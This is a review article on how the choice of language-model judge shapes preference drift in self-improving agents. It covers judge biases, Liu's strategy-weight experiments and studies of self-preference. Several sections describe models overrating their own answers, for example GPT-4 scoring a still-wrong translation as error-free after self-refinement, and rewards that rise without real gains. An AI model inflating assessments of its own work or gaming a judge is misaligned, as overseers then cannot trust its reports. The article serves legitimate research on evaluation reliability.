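# Evaluator identity and preference drift in self-improving language model agents

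## How an agent learns from a judge, and what can drift

A self-improving language model agent uses a large language model to attempt tasks, then changes its later behaviour according to how the attempts went. In arithmetic or programming, an automatic check can often settle whether an attempt succeeded. No such check exists for an essay, a piece of advice or a research plan, so developers often ask a language model, called the judge, which attempts were good. The judge's verdicts determine which behaviour the agent repeats, so a judge that favours bullet points or long answers can pass on that preference along with real improvements. Preference drift is an unwanted change in the agent's preferences that occurs over many rounds and that better performance does not explain.

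The judge may be the agent's own model, a related model from the same developer, or a model from another developer. Researchers disagree about whether outside judges cause more drift, whether self-judging does, or whether a judge's competence matters more than its identity.

### What a judge does

A judge is usually an ordinary language model with a special prompt. Depending on the prompt, it may score one answer, say from 1 to 10, or pick the better of two. The prompt may also include a reference answer for comparison, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends for factual questions where the judge's own knowledge may be unreliable.

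What the agent learns depends partly on whether the judge scores attempts individually or compares them in pairs. Scoring each attempt against a rubric (a checklist of criteria) uses fewer resources than comparing pairs, according to *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, but the result depends on how complete the rubric is. Pairwise comparison gives no absolute scale, so the better of two bad answers still wins. According to *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), it also makes judges more sensitive to surface traits such as wordiness and tone, while individual scoring is more vulnerable to answers written to fool the judge.

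Reference answers mostly help weak judges. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, tested eleven open models as judges on five sets of answer pairs for which humans had picked the winner. The judges matched the human choice 73.7 percent of the time with the paper's prompt and no reference, and 79.1 percent when they could consult an answer by GPT-4o. Compared with their scores under a simpler prompt, Llama-3-8B gained about 17 points with the reference, and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B gained less than one.

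Judges also have biases unrelated to who wrote the answer. One is position bias, a tendency to prefer whichever answer comes first, or whichever comes second. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) showed 21 judges every pair of answers in both orders and measured the gap between one slot's win rate and 50 percent. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19 for Qwen 3 8B. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, found that its judges on average favored the first answer in all five languages and on every criterion. The usual remedy is to ask the judge twice, with the order reversed the second time, and record a tie if the verdicts disagree.

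That remedy does not reduce length bias, the tendency to prefer longer answers whatever their quality, because the longer answer stays longer in either slot. The measured size of this bias depends heavily on the test. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their judges, including Llama 3.3 70B. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, instead gave judges pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other and a fair judge should have called a tie. On these pairs, the same Llama model chose the longer version more often than the shorter by 44 points, while Claude Sonnet 4 chose the shorter more often by 12 points. The kind of extra text may explain part of the difference. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), several judges rewarded authoritative-sounding clauses with no content, but answers with obvious padding lost votes.

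### One task through the loop

Liu (2026), in *Multimodal Evaluator Preference Collapse*, describes a loop small enough to follow by hand. The agent, DeepSeek-chat, has eleven strategies, each a short instruction placed before the task, such as "step by step", "critical check" or "synthesis". Each strategy has a weight, which is the probability that the agent will pick it, and all the weights start at one eleventh, or about 9.1 percent.

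Suppose the task is to say whether a short program works. The agent draws a strategy at random, say "critical check", and uses it to write one answer. It writes a second answer using "step by step", the fixed baseline. The judge reads the task and both answers and picks a winner. If "critical check" wins, the system multiplies its weight by 1.08; if it loses, by 0.96. The system then rescales all eleven weights to sum to one. Starting from equal weights, a single win raises "critical check" to 9.75 percent and lowers each of the others to 9.03 percent. A loss lowers it to 8.76 percent. These changes are small, but they carry over into every later draw.

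Because a win adds twice what a loss takes away, a strategy's weight grows on average (before rescaling) whenever it wins more than a third of its comparisons. A strategy that gets ahead by luck then comes up more often and has more chances to grow, so even a judge that chose at random would leave the agent favouring some strategies. The agent can also draw "step by step" as the candidate, in which case the judge compares two answers written under the same instruction. Liu acknowledges that this favours "step by step" even if all the strategies are equally good.

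### Three places to store a change

In Liu's loop, the verdicts change only the eleven strategy weights, not the language model, so resetting the weights restores the original agent. In a later paper, *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, Liu (2026) measured how much the wording of answers overlapped and found hardly more overlap within a strategy (0.066 on a scale from 0 to 1) than between strategies (0.061). The strategies differed more in format and length than in reasoning, so a preference among them is largely a preference about presentation.

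An agent can also save skills and memories. After a favourable verdict on the program, it might store a note to check loop boundaries first, or a piece of test code, and retrieve it when a similar task arrives. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes prompts, memory, tools and control logic in the agent's "scaffold", the machinery around the model. Changes to the scaffold are fast and fairly easy to inspect and undo, but a bad lesson can do harm every time the agent retrieves it.

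The remaining place is the model's own weights, the billions of numbers that training sets. Changes there cost more, take longer and can affect behaviour on every task. Two training methods recur in this literature:

- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes pairs of answers with a winner and a loser and adjusts the model so that the winner becomes more probable relative to the loser than it was in a fixed copy of the starting model.
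- Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) scores a group of attempts at the same task and makes the attempts that beat the group's average more probable and the others less so.

Shi and colleagues ran the DPO version at full scale. Their model wrote five answers to each of 60,000 instructions, compared all ten pairs of its answers to each instruction (600,000 verdicts in total), and trained on the best and worst answers. Even without reference answers at the judging stage, this raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 53.9 to 67.5 on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction-following. Self-judging can evidently improve a model, though the AlpacaEval score comes from another language model, a version of GPT-4.

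*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO to train a small model to write fiction, with a frozen copy of the starting model as judge. The judge compared attempts in pairs, and each attempt's reward was the fraction of the others it beat. *AudioRSI* (2026) adds the same kind of reward to a reward for correct answers when training a model to reason about sound.

### Who judges whom

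In self-judging, the same model writes the answers and judges them. A same-family judge is a separate model from the same family as the agent, as when GPT-5.4 judges GPT-5.4-mini. A cross-family judge comes from another family, as when GPT-4o judges DeepSeek-chat. Some papers use "evaluator architecture" to mean who judges whom, although in machine learning "architecture" normally means the design of a neural network. Liu uses the term in the first sense when naming "cross-model evaluator architecture" as the main risk factor for drift.

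Some judges do not fit neatly into one category. Motwani and colleagues' judge is identical to the agent at the start of training, but it is frozen, so after a thousand steps the agent differs from it. Shi and colleagues' models judge themselves, but they first trained on answers by DeepSeek-V3, and in one version they also consult those answers while judging. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) adds a category, inheritance, for a model fine-tuned from another model or trained on its output. Some of the paper's test models were Mistral models trained on GPT-4o's answers. GPT-4o counts as a cross-family judge for these models because it comes from a different developer, but they may well have picked up GPT-4o's style.

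Identity is also hard to isolate, and this is the main reason the question has no easy answer. Replacing one judge with another usually changes several things at once:

- the data the judge learned from
- the weights from which its training started
- its skill at the task
- its taste in style
- the software version that answers the request

Judges vary widely in skill. On JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs with objectively correct labels, Norman and colleagues found that chance-corrected agreement with the labels ranged from 0.27 for Mixtral 8x22B to 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6. Among OpenAI's models, it was 0.31 for GPT-4o and 0.61 for GPT-5.4, so a judge's family is a poor guide to its skill. Judges also vary in how strongly they prefer formatted text. When Soumik showed judges the same content in plain prose and with markdown headings, bullets and bold type, Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred the formatted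 version by 76 points and GPT-4o by 10.

An outside judge may use different criteria from the agent's own model. *DRACO* (2026) trains an agent, Qwen3.6-27B, with either GPT-5.4 or the agent's own model as judge. When both models wrote grading criteria for the same attempts, Qwen wrote fewer (3.8 per attempt against 5.1) and missed most of those GPT-5.4 had written. The goal the agent is trained towards therefore depends, to some extent, on which model is the judge.

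The software version can affect whether a study finds an effect. In an audit, Liu ran the same protocol on GPT-4o in May 2026 and again in June, under the same version label, and found strong effects in all eight May runs and none in the eight June runs. Liu attributes the difference to an unannounced update. But a test on 27 June through a different access service found strong effects again, so the service that relayed the earlier calls may also be the cause. The audit's comparison of outside judges with self-judging changes the judge, the version and the number of runs together, so any of these could produce a difference between the two conditions.

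### Distance, direction and merit

Suppose those problems were solved and a study found that one judge moved an agent more than another did. That would still leave open whether the agent had moved somewhere worse. Liu's main measure, the coupling coefficient, shows why. It compares the strategy weights an agent ends up with in domain B after earlier training in domain A with the weights it learns from B alone:

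$$\gamma_{A\to B} = \frac{\lVert w_{A\to B} - w_B\rVert}{\lVert w_B\rVert}$$

Suppose an agent has three strategies, whose weights after training on B alone are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. If earlier training on A changes these weights to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the coefficient is 0.2. If it changes them to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the coefficient is also 0.2. If the first strategy is best for B, the agent has improved in the first case and got worse in the second, but the coefficient is the same because it measures only the distance between the two sets of weights.

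The same holds for training that changes a model's weights. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) tracks how far a model's output probabilities move from those of its starting point, and this distance grew steadily while the training rewards for mathematics and general answer quality also rose. However, distance and reward can both increase without the model's answers getting better. When Motwani and colleagues studied training against a fixed rubric, the reward rose almost to its maximum, but the model's win rate against its untrained self, with GPT-5.2 as the outside judge, did not consistently improve. To tell whether a change made the model better or worse, researchers need a measure that was not used in training, such as correct answers, human ratings or at least a different judge.

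Concentration on a few strategies raises a similar problem. If step-by-step answers are right more often, an agent that learns well should come to favour them, and its uneven weights are justified. Liu measures unevenness as the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean, which is zero when all strategies are equally likely. The index was 0.251 when a check for correct answers replaced the judge, 0.716 with coin flips, and 1.464 with GPT-4o. Liu attributes the gap between 0.251 and 1.464 to the judge.

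I would not put much weight on that estimate.

The correctness check treats two right or two wrong answers as a tie and doesn't change the weights, which keeps the index low regardless of how good the strategies are. Coin flips are a fairer baseline, and they alone produce about half of the GPT-4o figure. The published numbers also don't fit the published rule. Winning all sixteen rounds would multiply a strategy's weight by about 3.4. From an even start, that would give it roughly 25 percent of the total weight and an index of about 0.57. Liu reports 48.4 percent for "step by step" after sixteen rounds, and even the coin-flip index is above 0.57. The runs must have used larger steps, more rounds or an uneven start, or else the figures contain an error. Until someone reconciles them, the figures illustrate the difference between concentration that strategies earn and concentration that the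 judge creates, but they don't show how large it is.

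## The view that an outside judge causes more drift than self-judging

An outside judge may cause more drift because its tastes differ from the agent's, and an agent that learns from its verdicts may gradually adopt those tastes. When an agent judges its own answers, learning from the verdicts may change it little, since its tastes already shaped those answers. Liu's experiment with DeepSeek-chat is the most direct attempt to test this basic argument. In all 26 runs with three outside judges, the preferences the agent learned on one kind of task affected its preferences on another kind. When the agent judged itself, this happened in one of 30 runs. Liu concludes that self-judging gives "near-complete immunity" to this kind of drift.

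### How the experiment works

DeepSeek-chat answers eight text tasks and eight "visual" tasks. *EPC* (2026), an anonymous protocol paper that compiles measurements from this experiment and its successors, gives the examples of explaining how a vaccine works (text) and describing how to compose a photograph of a sunset (visual). Eight of the agent's eleven strategies are for text, such as "evidence" (cite specific facts) and "synthesis" (combine several perspectives). The other three are for visual tasks, such as breaking a spatial problem into geometric parts.

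In each round, the agent draws a strategy, and the judge compares an answer written with it against one written with the "step by step" baseline. A win adds 0.08 to that strategy's weight and a loss subtracts 0.04, with a minimum weight of 0.001. The system then rescales the weights.

This additive rule comes from *EPC*. Unlike the multiplicative formula in Liu's original paper, it reproduces the published weights closely, so the experiment probably used addition.

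The difference matters a lot. If the agent draws "evidence" from the equal starting weights of 0.0909 and wins, the weights sum to 1.08 before rescaling, and the new weight of "evidence" is

$$\frac{0.0909 + 0.08}{1.08} = 0.158$$

The other ten fall to 0.084 each. If "evidence" had lost, its weight would have fallen to 0.053. A single win therefore makes a strategy almost twice as likely to come up in the next round, and seven wins in a row would take it from 9 percent to 47 percent. With steps this large, luck in the first few rounds can decide which strategy the agent favours. The larger step for wins also makes mistaken rewards harder to correct, since one loss undoes only about half of a mistaken win, although *EPC* defends it as a way to correct them more aggressively.

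To find out whether preferences carry over between kinds of task, Liu trains the agent in four phases:

1. Text tasks, starting from equal weights.
2. Visual tasks, starting from equal weights.
3. Visual tasks, starting from the weights at the end of phase 1.
4. Text tasks, starting from the weights at the end of phase 2.

If the earlier text training had no lasting effect, the agent's weights at the end of phase 3 should be close to those in phase 2, and its weights at the end of phase 4 should be close to those in phase 1.

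### How Liu measures drift

The concentration index is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. It reaches about 3.16 when one strategy has all the weight. After sixteen rounds with GPT-4o as judge, "step by step" had 48.4 percent of the weight and "evidence" had 19.2 percent. Three strategies had 6.0 percent each, and the other six had between 1.0 and 3.4 percent each. The standard deviation of these weights is 0.133 and their mean is 0.0909, which gives an index of 1.464.

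The coupling coefficient, γ, compares the final weights of phases 3 and 2 for text to visual, and those of phases 4 and 1 for visual to text. It is close to zero when two agents put nearly all their weight on the same strategy. Liu interprets values above 1 as a sign that the agent became more concentrated after switching tasks, but γ is also about 1.41 when two equally concentrated agents put nearly all their weight on different strategies.

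Liu also uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), which compares each set of weights with the average of the two:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \ln\frac{q_i}{m_i}, \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)$$

Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) ranges from 0 for agents with identical weights to ln 2, about 0.693, for agents with no strategy in common. For example, weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 differ from weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 by a γ of 0.2 and a JSD of only about 0.005.

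### The results

The concentration index was 0.461 with self-judging and 1.464 with GPT-4o as the judge. It averaged 0.716 over 200 simulated runs with coin flips, so on these figures self-judging produced less concentration than chance. Liu suggests that self-judging may help preserve a variety of strategies.

The figures are less comparable than they look. The one for GPT-4o comes from a single run of sixteen rounds that mixed text and visual tasks, while the self-judging figure comes from text tasks only. When Liu measured self-judging again for the later audit, the average over ten runs was 0.741, slightly above the figure for coin flips. The correctness check's figure of 0.251 also partly reflects coin flips, which Liu used for the visual tasks because they have no correct answers.

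The evidence on carry-over is much more extensive:

| Judge | Visual tasks | Runs | Rounds per phase | γ, text to visual | γ, visual to text | Runs with γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Text descriptions | 8 | 30 | 1.176 | 1.089 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Real images | 10 | 30 | 1.145 | 0.937 | 0 |
| Qwen3.7-plus | Text descriptions | 8 | 30 | 1.059 | 1.008 | 0 |
| DashScope gui-plus | Text descriptions | 10 | 50 | 0.273 | 0.341 | 7 |
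| DeepSeek-chat (self-judging) | Text descriptions | 30 | 30 | 0.033 | 0.023 | 29 |

Chance alone can't explain the gap between the last row and the first three. The gap also isn't specific to one developer's models, since OpenAI makes the two GPT models and Alibaba makes Qwen. The JSD shows the same gap: it is 0.230 for Qwen3.7-plus and 0.003 for self-judging. Liu also gives a JSD of 0.316 for GPT-4o, but according to the later audit, nobody stored the weights needed to calculate it.

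The self-judging average of 0.033 comes from a single run, since γ was zero in the other 29. In that run, γ was 0.996 from text to visual and 0.683 in the other direction, about as high as with an outside judge. The audit raises the possibility that γ was zero in the other runs because the judge couldn't tell the answers apart.

Not every outside judge produced strong carry-over. With gui-plus, seven of ten runs had none. Liu argues that fifty rounds per phase are enough for the agent to settle on one strategy for everything, which leaves no difference for γ to detect. Liu may be right, but gui-plus was the only judge tested at fifty rounds, so the judge itself could also be the reason. In the audit, a different Qwen model gave zero in 83 percent of its runs at thirty rounds.

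Liu also began a test with Qwen-plus but ran out of API credit after seven of the thirty planned runs. The published averages, 1.119 and 0.988, leave out two runs in which γ was zero. With those runs included, the averages fall to about 0.80 and 0.71. Both are still far higher than under self-judging, but zeros also occurred with an outside judge at thirty rounds.

Liu ran several variations to check that the carry-over wasn't an artefact of the design:

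- With "step by step" removed from the strategies the agent could draw, and Qwen3.7-max as judge, γ was 1.038 and 1.077 over ten runs.
- With equal steps for wins and losses, the JSD was 0.20 and 0.22 over three runs.
- With other models as the agent, it was 0.26 and 0.16, again over three runs.
- With no change of task, it was 0.049 for text followed by more text and 0.119 for visual tasks followed by more visual tasks.

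The first three variations support Liu's claim that carry-over doesn't depend on one detail of the setup. The last shows that some carry-over doesn't come from switching tasks. Liu compares an agent at the end of phase 3, which has trained for sixty rounds, with one that has trained for thirty. Extra training on the same kind of task can change the weights too, and for visual tasks the resulting JSD was about half the figure for Qwen3.7-plus. None of these variations addresses the comparison between outside judges and self-judging.

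### Three possible explanations

Liu proposes three reasons why GPT-4o might cause more concentration than self-judging, but says that the experiment establishes an association without isolating any of them. Isolating one would require, for example, using a judge from a different model family on the same tasks, or comparing a judge trained on human ratings with the same model before that training.

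Human raters tend to prefer structured answers, so GPT-4o may have learned to prefer them in training. It would then pick "step by step" more often, which would make the phrase more common and lead to it being picked again. This is plausible, but DeepSeek-chat was also trained to please users, so GPT-4o's preference would have to be stronger or different to cause more drift.

If GPT-4o always rewarded "step by step", there should be little carry-over and γ should be low, because the agent would end up favouring that strategy whatever it had trained on before. But γ was high. In Liu's initial thirty-round run with GPT-4o, the agent that trained on text came to favour "synthesis" and still favoured it after switching to visual tasks. The agent that trained on visual tasks came to favour "step by step" and still favoured it after switching to text. Liu calls this "strategy inversion", but each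 agent kept its first favourite, as one would expect if early wins mattered more than the judge's preference. Liu also notes that the direction of the swap didn't recur consistently in later runs.

Judges often show self-preference, meaning they favour their own answers more than the quality justifies. Liu suggests that DeepSeek-chat accepts a variety of strategies more readily when it judges itself because all the answers are its own. GPT-4o, the outside judge, has no such reason to be lenient. But DeepSeek-chat wrote both answers in every round, so self-preference in the usual sense gives neither one an advantage. Liu's explanation requires a judge that is more open to different styles when it recognises its own work.

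*Contagion Networks* (Liu, 2026), a later paper by the same author, gives evidence against this view. Liu had three agents judge one another and measured how far each agent's verdicts moved the others' strategy weights. The overall measure equals 1 if the agents have no effect on one another. It was 1.402 for three copies of DeepSeek-chat and 1.296 for a mix of GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Claude. If every agent had the same effect on every other, these figures would correspond to coefficients of about 0.20 and 0.15. When Liu removed the instructions that gave the DeepSeek copies different preferences, the measure rose to 1.498, which Liu attributes to preferences that copies of one model share. Copies that judge one another aren't quite the same as one agent that judges itself, and the samples were small (four runs for the mixed group). Still, if a model judged variety in its own answers less strictly,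 the DeepSeek group's weights should have moved less than the mixed group's.

**Subjective visual tasks.** The concentration index was 1.464 for visual tasks and 1.348 for text. Liu suggests that visual tasks leave more room for the judge's taste because they rarely have a correct answer. This would explain a difference between kinds of task, but it would explain a difference between judges only if outside judges were especially prone to following their taste. A simpler explanation for the two numbers depends on how "step by step" gained its weight.

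### A strategy that competes with itself

"Step by step" can gain 0.08 only when the agent draws it as the candidate, so that it competes with itself, and the candidate wins. When it beats another strategy as the baseline, the other strategy loses 0.04 and "step by step" gains only a little from the rescaling.

The published weights allow a rough reconstruction of the sixteen rounds with GPT-4o. Three strategies finished with exactly 6.0 percent, presumably because the agent never drew them. Under the additive rule, this implies about nine wins and seven losses across all the strategies. The simplest history that reproduces every published weight to within a percentage point has seven wins for "step by step", two for "evidence" and seven losses among the remaining six strategies.

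If this reconstruction is right, "step by step" reached 48.4 percent mainly by beating itself seven times out of seven. Those rounds don't measure whether GPT-4o prefers step-by-step answers to other kinds. If both sides were equally likely to win each round, the candidate would win all seven only once in 128 attempts, so something may have given it an advantage, possibly position bias. The prompt in *EPC* always puts the candidate first, which contradicts Liu's reason for ruling out position bias, that the two answers swapped places from round to round.

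The other nine rounds are more informative because they compared "step by step" with a different strategy. "Step by step" won seven of them, which is some evidence that GPT-4o favors step-by-step answers, but fair coin flips would produce seven or more wins about 9 percent of the time.

Liu uses the coin-flip figure to account for the baseline's built-in advantage. This works only if the judge has no bias towards the candidate. Removing "step by step" from the candidates is a better test, and when Liu did this, strong carry-over persisted. But that test used a Qwen judge and measured γ, so we can't tell from it how much of GPT-4o's 1.464 would remain.

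The judge's prompt raises another doubt about what the verdicts measure. In *EPC*'s version, the judge sees the name of each strategy and only the first 300 characters of each answer. In the later audit, Liu found that "step by step" answers averaged 1,428 characters, so a judge with this prompt would typically see about a fifth of such an answer, along with the "step by step" label. Any preference it showed could be a response to the label or the opening lines.

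### Visual tasks without pictures

For most judges, the visual tasks contained no images. The agent read a question about a photograph or a painting and wrote an answer, which the judge then read. Liu calls this a significant limitation, since an instruction such as "construct a visual mental image" may not mean much without an image. The combined weight of the three visual strategies fell from 27.3 percent to 9.1 percent. Liu treats this as a sign that GPT-4o discourages visual reasoning, but concedes that it may partly be an artefact of tasks without images. In the reconstruction above, the fall depends on just three verdicts.

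The gap between the text and visual concentration figures may be even weaker evidence. Text and visual tasks alternated within one run. If "step by step" also won the final round, its weight just before that round was 44.3 percent. The weights at that point give an index of 1.348, exactly the figure Liu reports for text. The two figures therefore probably describe the same agent one round apart, and the apparent effect of visual tasks would be one extra win in a comparison of "step by step" with itself.

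The runs with GPT-4o-mini did use real images, and γ remained high, which shows that carry-over doesn't depend on text descriptions. However, DeepSeek-chat accepts only text, so the judge could presumably see pictures that the agent couldn't. Liu also didn't test self-judging with images, so the main comparison rests on tasks described in words.

### Conflicting advice

Liu gives developers two different recommendations. After presenting the results on carry-over, Liu advises them to prefer self-judging or a group of several judges. In the discussion, Liu recommends at least two judges from different families for any system that learns from a judge. Self-judging alone would meet the first recommendation but not the second.

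The conflict arises partly because low drift and good judgement are different goals. Liu warns that self-judging might appeal to developers because it looks stable, even if it is worse at assessing quality. A judge from a second model family can check the self-judge's assessments, but it might introduce the outside preferences that the experiment was about.

Both recommendations allow for a group of judges, but every run in this experiment used one. The evidence for groups comes from *Contagion Networks*, where Liu found over four runs that a committee of three judges reduced the spread of preferences by about 69 percent compared with one judge. Liu argues that when judges have different preferences, those preferences partly cancel out. This could work with judges from several model families, or with copies of one model given different instructions.

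## The view that a model judging itself drifts further

The view just described treats the match between an agent's tastes and its own verdicts as a source of stability. On the opposing view, the match removes a check: if a model likes its own bad habits, self-judging rewards them, and each round can make them stronger. The argument has four steps:

1. A model favours its own output more than the quality justifies.
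2. When the model is also the judge, its verdicts reinforce the output it favours.
3. The next version of the model produces more of that output.
4. Nothing outside the loop objects, so the habit keeps growing.

Most studies test whether models favour their own output. A few follow a self-improvement loop over several rounds, and fewer still train a new version of the model. Researchers rarely repeat the loop with an outside judge to see whether that judge would have rejected the output.

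The argument also requires more than self-preference, because the agent usually writes all the competing answers, as in Liu's experiment. The judge must prefer some of its own answers to others, for example the most typical ones.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), a theoretical paper, analyses a loop in which this is true by definition. The reward for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is its log-probability under the current model $\pi_t$, so the model gets the most reward for what it was already most likely to write. Training then aims for a new model $\pi_{t+1}$ that satisfies the following equation for any two answers $y$ and $y'$:

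$$\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y'\mid x)}{\pi_t(y'\mid x)} = \log \pi_t(y\mid x) - \log \pi_t(y'\mid x)$$

If training hit this target exactly, the odds between the two answers would square in every round. Suppose the model writes one answer 60 percent of the time and the other 40 percent. The more common answer would rise to 69 percent after one round, 84 percent after two and 96 percent after three. Real training only approximates the target, and its settings affect how fast the percentages change.

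A judge that shares the agent's preferences can still change the agent a great deal. The change is an improvement if the answer the agent already favoured is the better one, but otherwise it entrenches a mistake. However, an ordinary judge writes out a score, which may not closely follow the model's own probabilities.

### Evidence that models favour their own answers

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* whether models prefer their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarised 2,000 news articles from two datasets that also included human summaries. Each model then saw one of its own summaries next to one by another model or a human, both unlabelled. It chose the better summary in one test and identified its own in another. The researchers ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the model's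 confidence.

GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5 percent accuracy. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 all favoured their own summaries, most strongly when comparing them with human ones. Some of that preference could be deserved, since the better of two writers should prefer its own work. But for each pair of models, the two preference scores added up to more than 1. If GPT-4 gives its own summaries 0.7 against GPT-3.5's, for example, GPT-3.5 should give its own only 0.3. If GPT-3.5 gives its own 0.5, at least one of them is overrating itself. The results for Llama 2 are less reliable, because it changed its choice in 89 percent of comparisons when the order of the summaries changed, compared with 25 percent for GPT-4.

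The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to pick out their own summaries, using examples from 500 articles. Accuracy rose above 90 percent, and self-preference rose roughly linearly with it, even when they trained a model on one news collection and tested it on the other. Because the training rewarded the models only for identifying their summaries, the result suggests that recognition contributes to self-preference. In another test, they swapped the names on the summaries, and on one of the two collections GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred the summary that carried their own name.

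Panickssery and colleagues describe this as initial evidence and acknowledge that they didn't control for summary quality. A model may also favour its own answers without recognising them. A reader of the forum post *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* pointed out that a judge that works out its own answer to a question will tend to agree with another copy of itself. Panickssery and colleagues suggested that self-training could amplify the bias, but they didn't train any model on its own verdicts.

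### Newer models

The models in that study are now several generations old. Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026), in *GAUGE*, used much newer judges to assess 25 customer-service agents, which ran on 14 models from six developers. Each agent talked to simulated customers of a shop or an airline, and the judges scored the conversations from 1 to 7. The researchers compared Claude Opus 4.8 with GPT-5.5 as follows, where each term is a judge's average score for a group of agents:

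$$(\text{Opus}_{\text{Claude}} - \text{GPT}_{\text{Claude}}) - (\text{Opus}_{\text{other}} - \text{GPT}_{\text{other}}) = 0.75$$

GPT-5.5 gave scores about 0.8 points lower than Opus 4.8 on average, but the subtraction removes any constant difference between the judges. Since six of the 25 agents were Claude models, these figures imply that Opus 4.8 scored Claude agents about 1.4 points higher than GPT-5.5 did, and the other agents about 0.6 points higher. A second pair of judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4, gave a similar result of 0.67.

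Bodhwani and colleagues call this self-preference within a family. None of the 25 agents ran on Opus 4.8 or Sonnet 4.5, so the Claude judges scored agents built on other Claude models but never on their own. The figure also doesn't show whether Opus 4.8 overrates Claude agents or GPT-5.5 underrates them.

The study also checked automatically whether each task succeeded, and the results make the second possibility hard to dismiss. The two agents that ran on Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest success rates, 87 and 84 percent, but Opus 4.8 ranked them fourth and sixth and put three GPT agents at the top. GPT-5.5 put the same three GPT agents first and ranked the two Claude agents ninth and eighth. Both judges therefore ranked these Claude agents lower than their success rates would, and GPT-5.5 ranked them lower still. The judges were also scoring the quality of service, so a ranking that differs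 from the success rates isn't necessarily wrong.

A difference in how widely the judges spread their scores could also explain part of the 0.75. The Claude agents were among the strongest, so if Opus 4.8 scored strong agents of every family more generously, the gap between its scores and GPT-5.5's would be larger for Claude.

The two judges ranked the agents similarly, with a correlation of 0.92. This is reassuring when choosing between a strong agent and a weak one, but less so when a self-improving agent compares its own attempts at the same task, which are often close in quality. When two agents' success rates were less than ten percentage points apart, Opus 4.8 preferred the less successful one in 31 percent of pairs, compared with under 1 percent when the rates were further apart. A small bias could decide many of these close comparisons.

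Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026) test self-preference more directly in *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* Seven models handled simulated customer complaints, and four of them also served as judges. The judges gave scores from 1 to 5 for how fairly the agent treated the customer, how it ran the process and how appropriate the remedy was. To make strict and lenient judges comparable, the researchers expressed each score in standard deviations from that judge's average. They then subtracted the other three judges' average score for the same conversation.

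All four judges gave their largest advantage to their own model. That advantage was 0.27 standard deviations for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.19 for Qwen3-32B, 0.15 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 0.09 for GPT-5. On the original scale, that is a little under 0.3 points for Llama and about 0.07 for GPT-5.

The paper describes the effect as a preference for the judge's own family, but these figures cover only cases where the judge and the agent were the same model. GPT-5 was the only judge that also scored other models from its family. It gave GPT-4o no significant advantage, and it scored GPT-4o mini 0.12 standard deviations lower than the other judges did. So GPT-5 showed slight self-preference but no general family preference, whereas the Claude judges in the customer-service study may have shown family preference.

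The complaint study also found fairly stable rankings. All four judges put GPT-5 first and DeepSeek-V4-Pro second, and Llama ranked itself fifth of seven despite having the strongest self-preference. Both 2026 studies measure a judge's bias by comparing it with other judges, which may also be biased, so neither shows how much of the bias would remain after properly controlling for answer quality.

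### Evidence from repeated rounds

The best-known studies of self-judging over several rounds date from 2024 and used models of that time. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, studied self-refinement, in which a model criticises its own answer and then rewrites it. Six models did this on translation, text generation and mathematics. In the translation test, each model listed the errors in its own work, losing one point for a minor error and five for a major one, down to a minimum of −25. It kept a rewrite only if it scored it higher than the previous version. Self-bias is the average difference between the model's score $\hat\theta_i$ and the true score $\theta_i$:

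$$\text{Bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat\theta_i - \theta_i)$$

Most of the true scores came from an automatic measure that compares each translation with a human one. As a check, a graduate student scored 50 translations from Yoruba before the first rewrite and after the tenth. By the student's scores, GPT-4's bias rose from 8.06 to 14.6, Gemini's from 9.62 to 17.6 and GPT-3.5's from 19.6 to 21.9. The translations became more fluent over the ten rounds but no more accurate.

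In one example, the original sentence was about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic and no longer were. GPT-4 first translated this as "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes", and both GPT-4 and the human scored the translation −11. After two rewrites, the translation still described rats developing diabetes and the human still scored it −11, but GPT-4 scored it 0, which means no errors.

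This fits the argument well, but some of the growth would occur with any imperfect judge. If a judge's scores contain random errors, a rule that keeps only higher-scoring versions will select errors in the answer's favour. The same problem affects a second test by Xu and colleagues, in which three models each wrote several translations of a sentence and picked the best. Their bias grew with the number of translations:

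| Translations to choose from | DeepSeek-MoE | Mixtral | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.8 | 12.4 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 16.1 | 10.1 | 14.1 |
| 8 | 16.7 | 13.0 | 19.8 |
| 16 | 18.0 | 16.9 | 20.7 |
| 32 | 18.5 | 18.5 | 20.9 |

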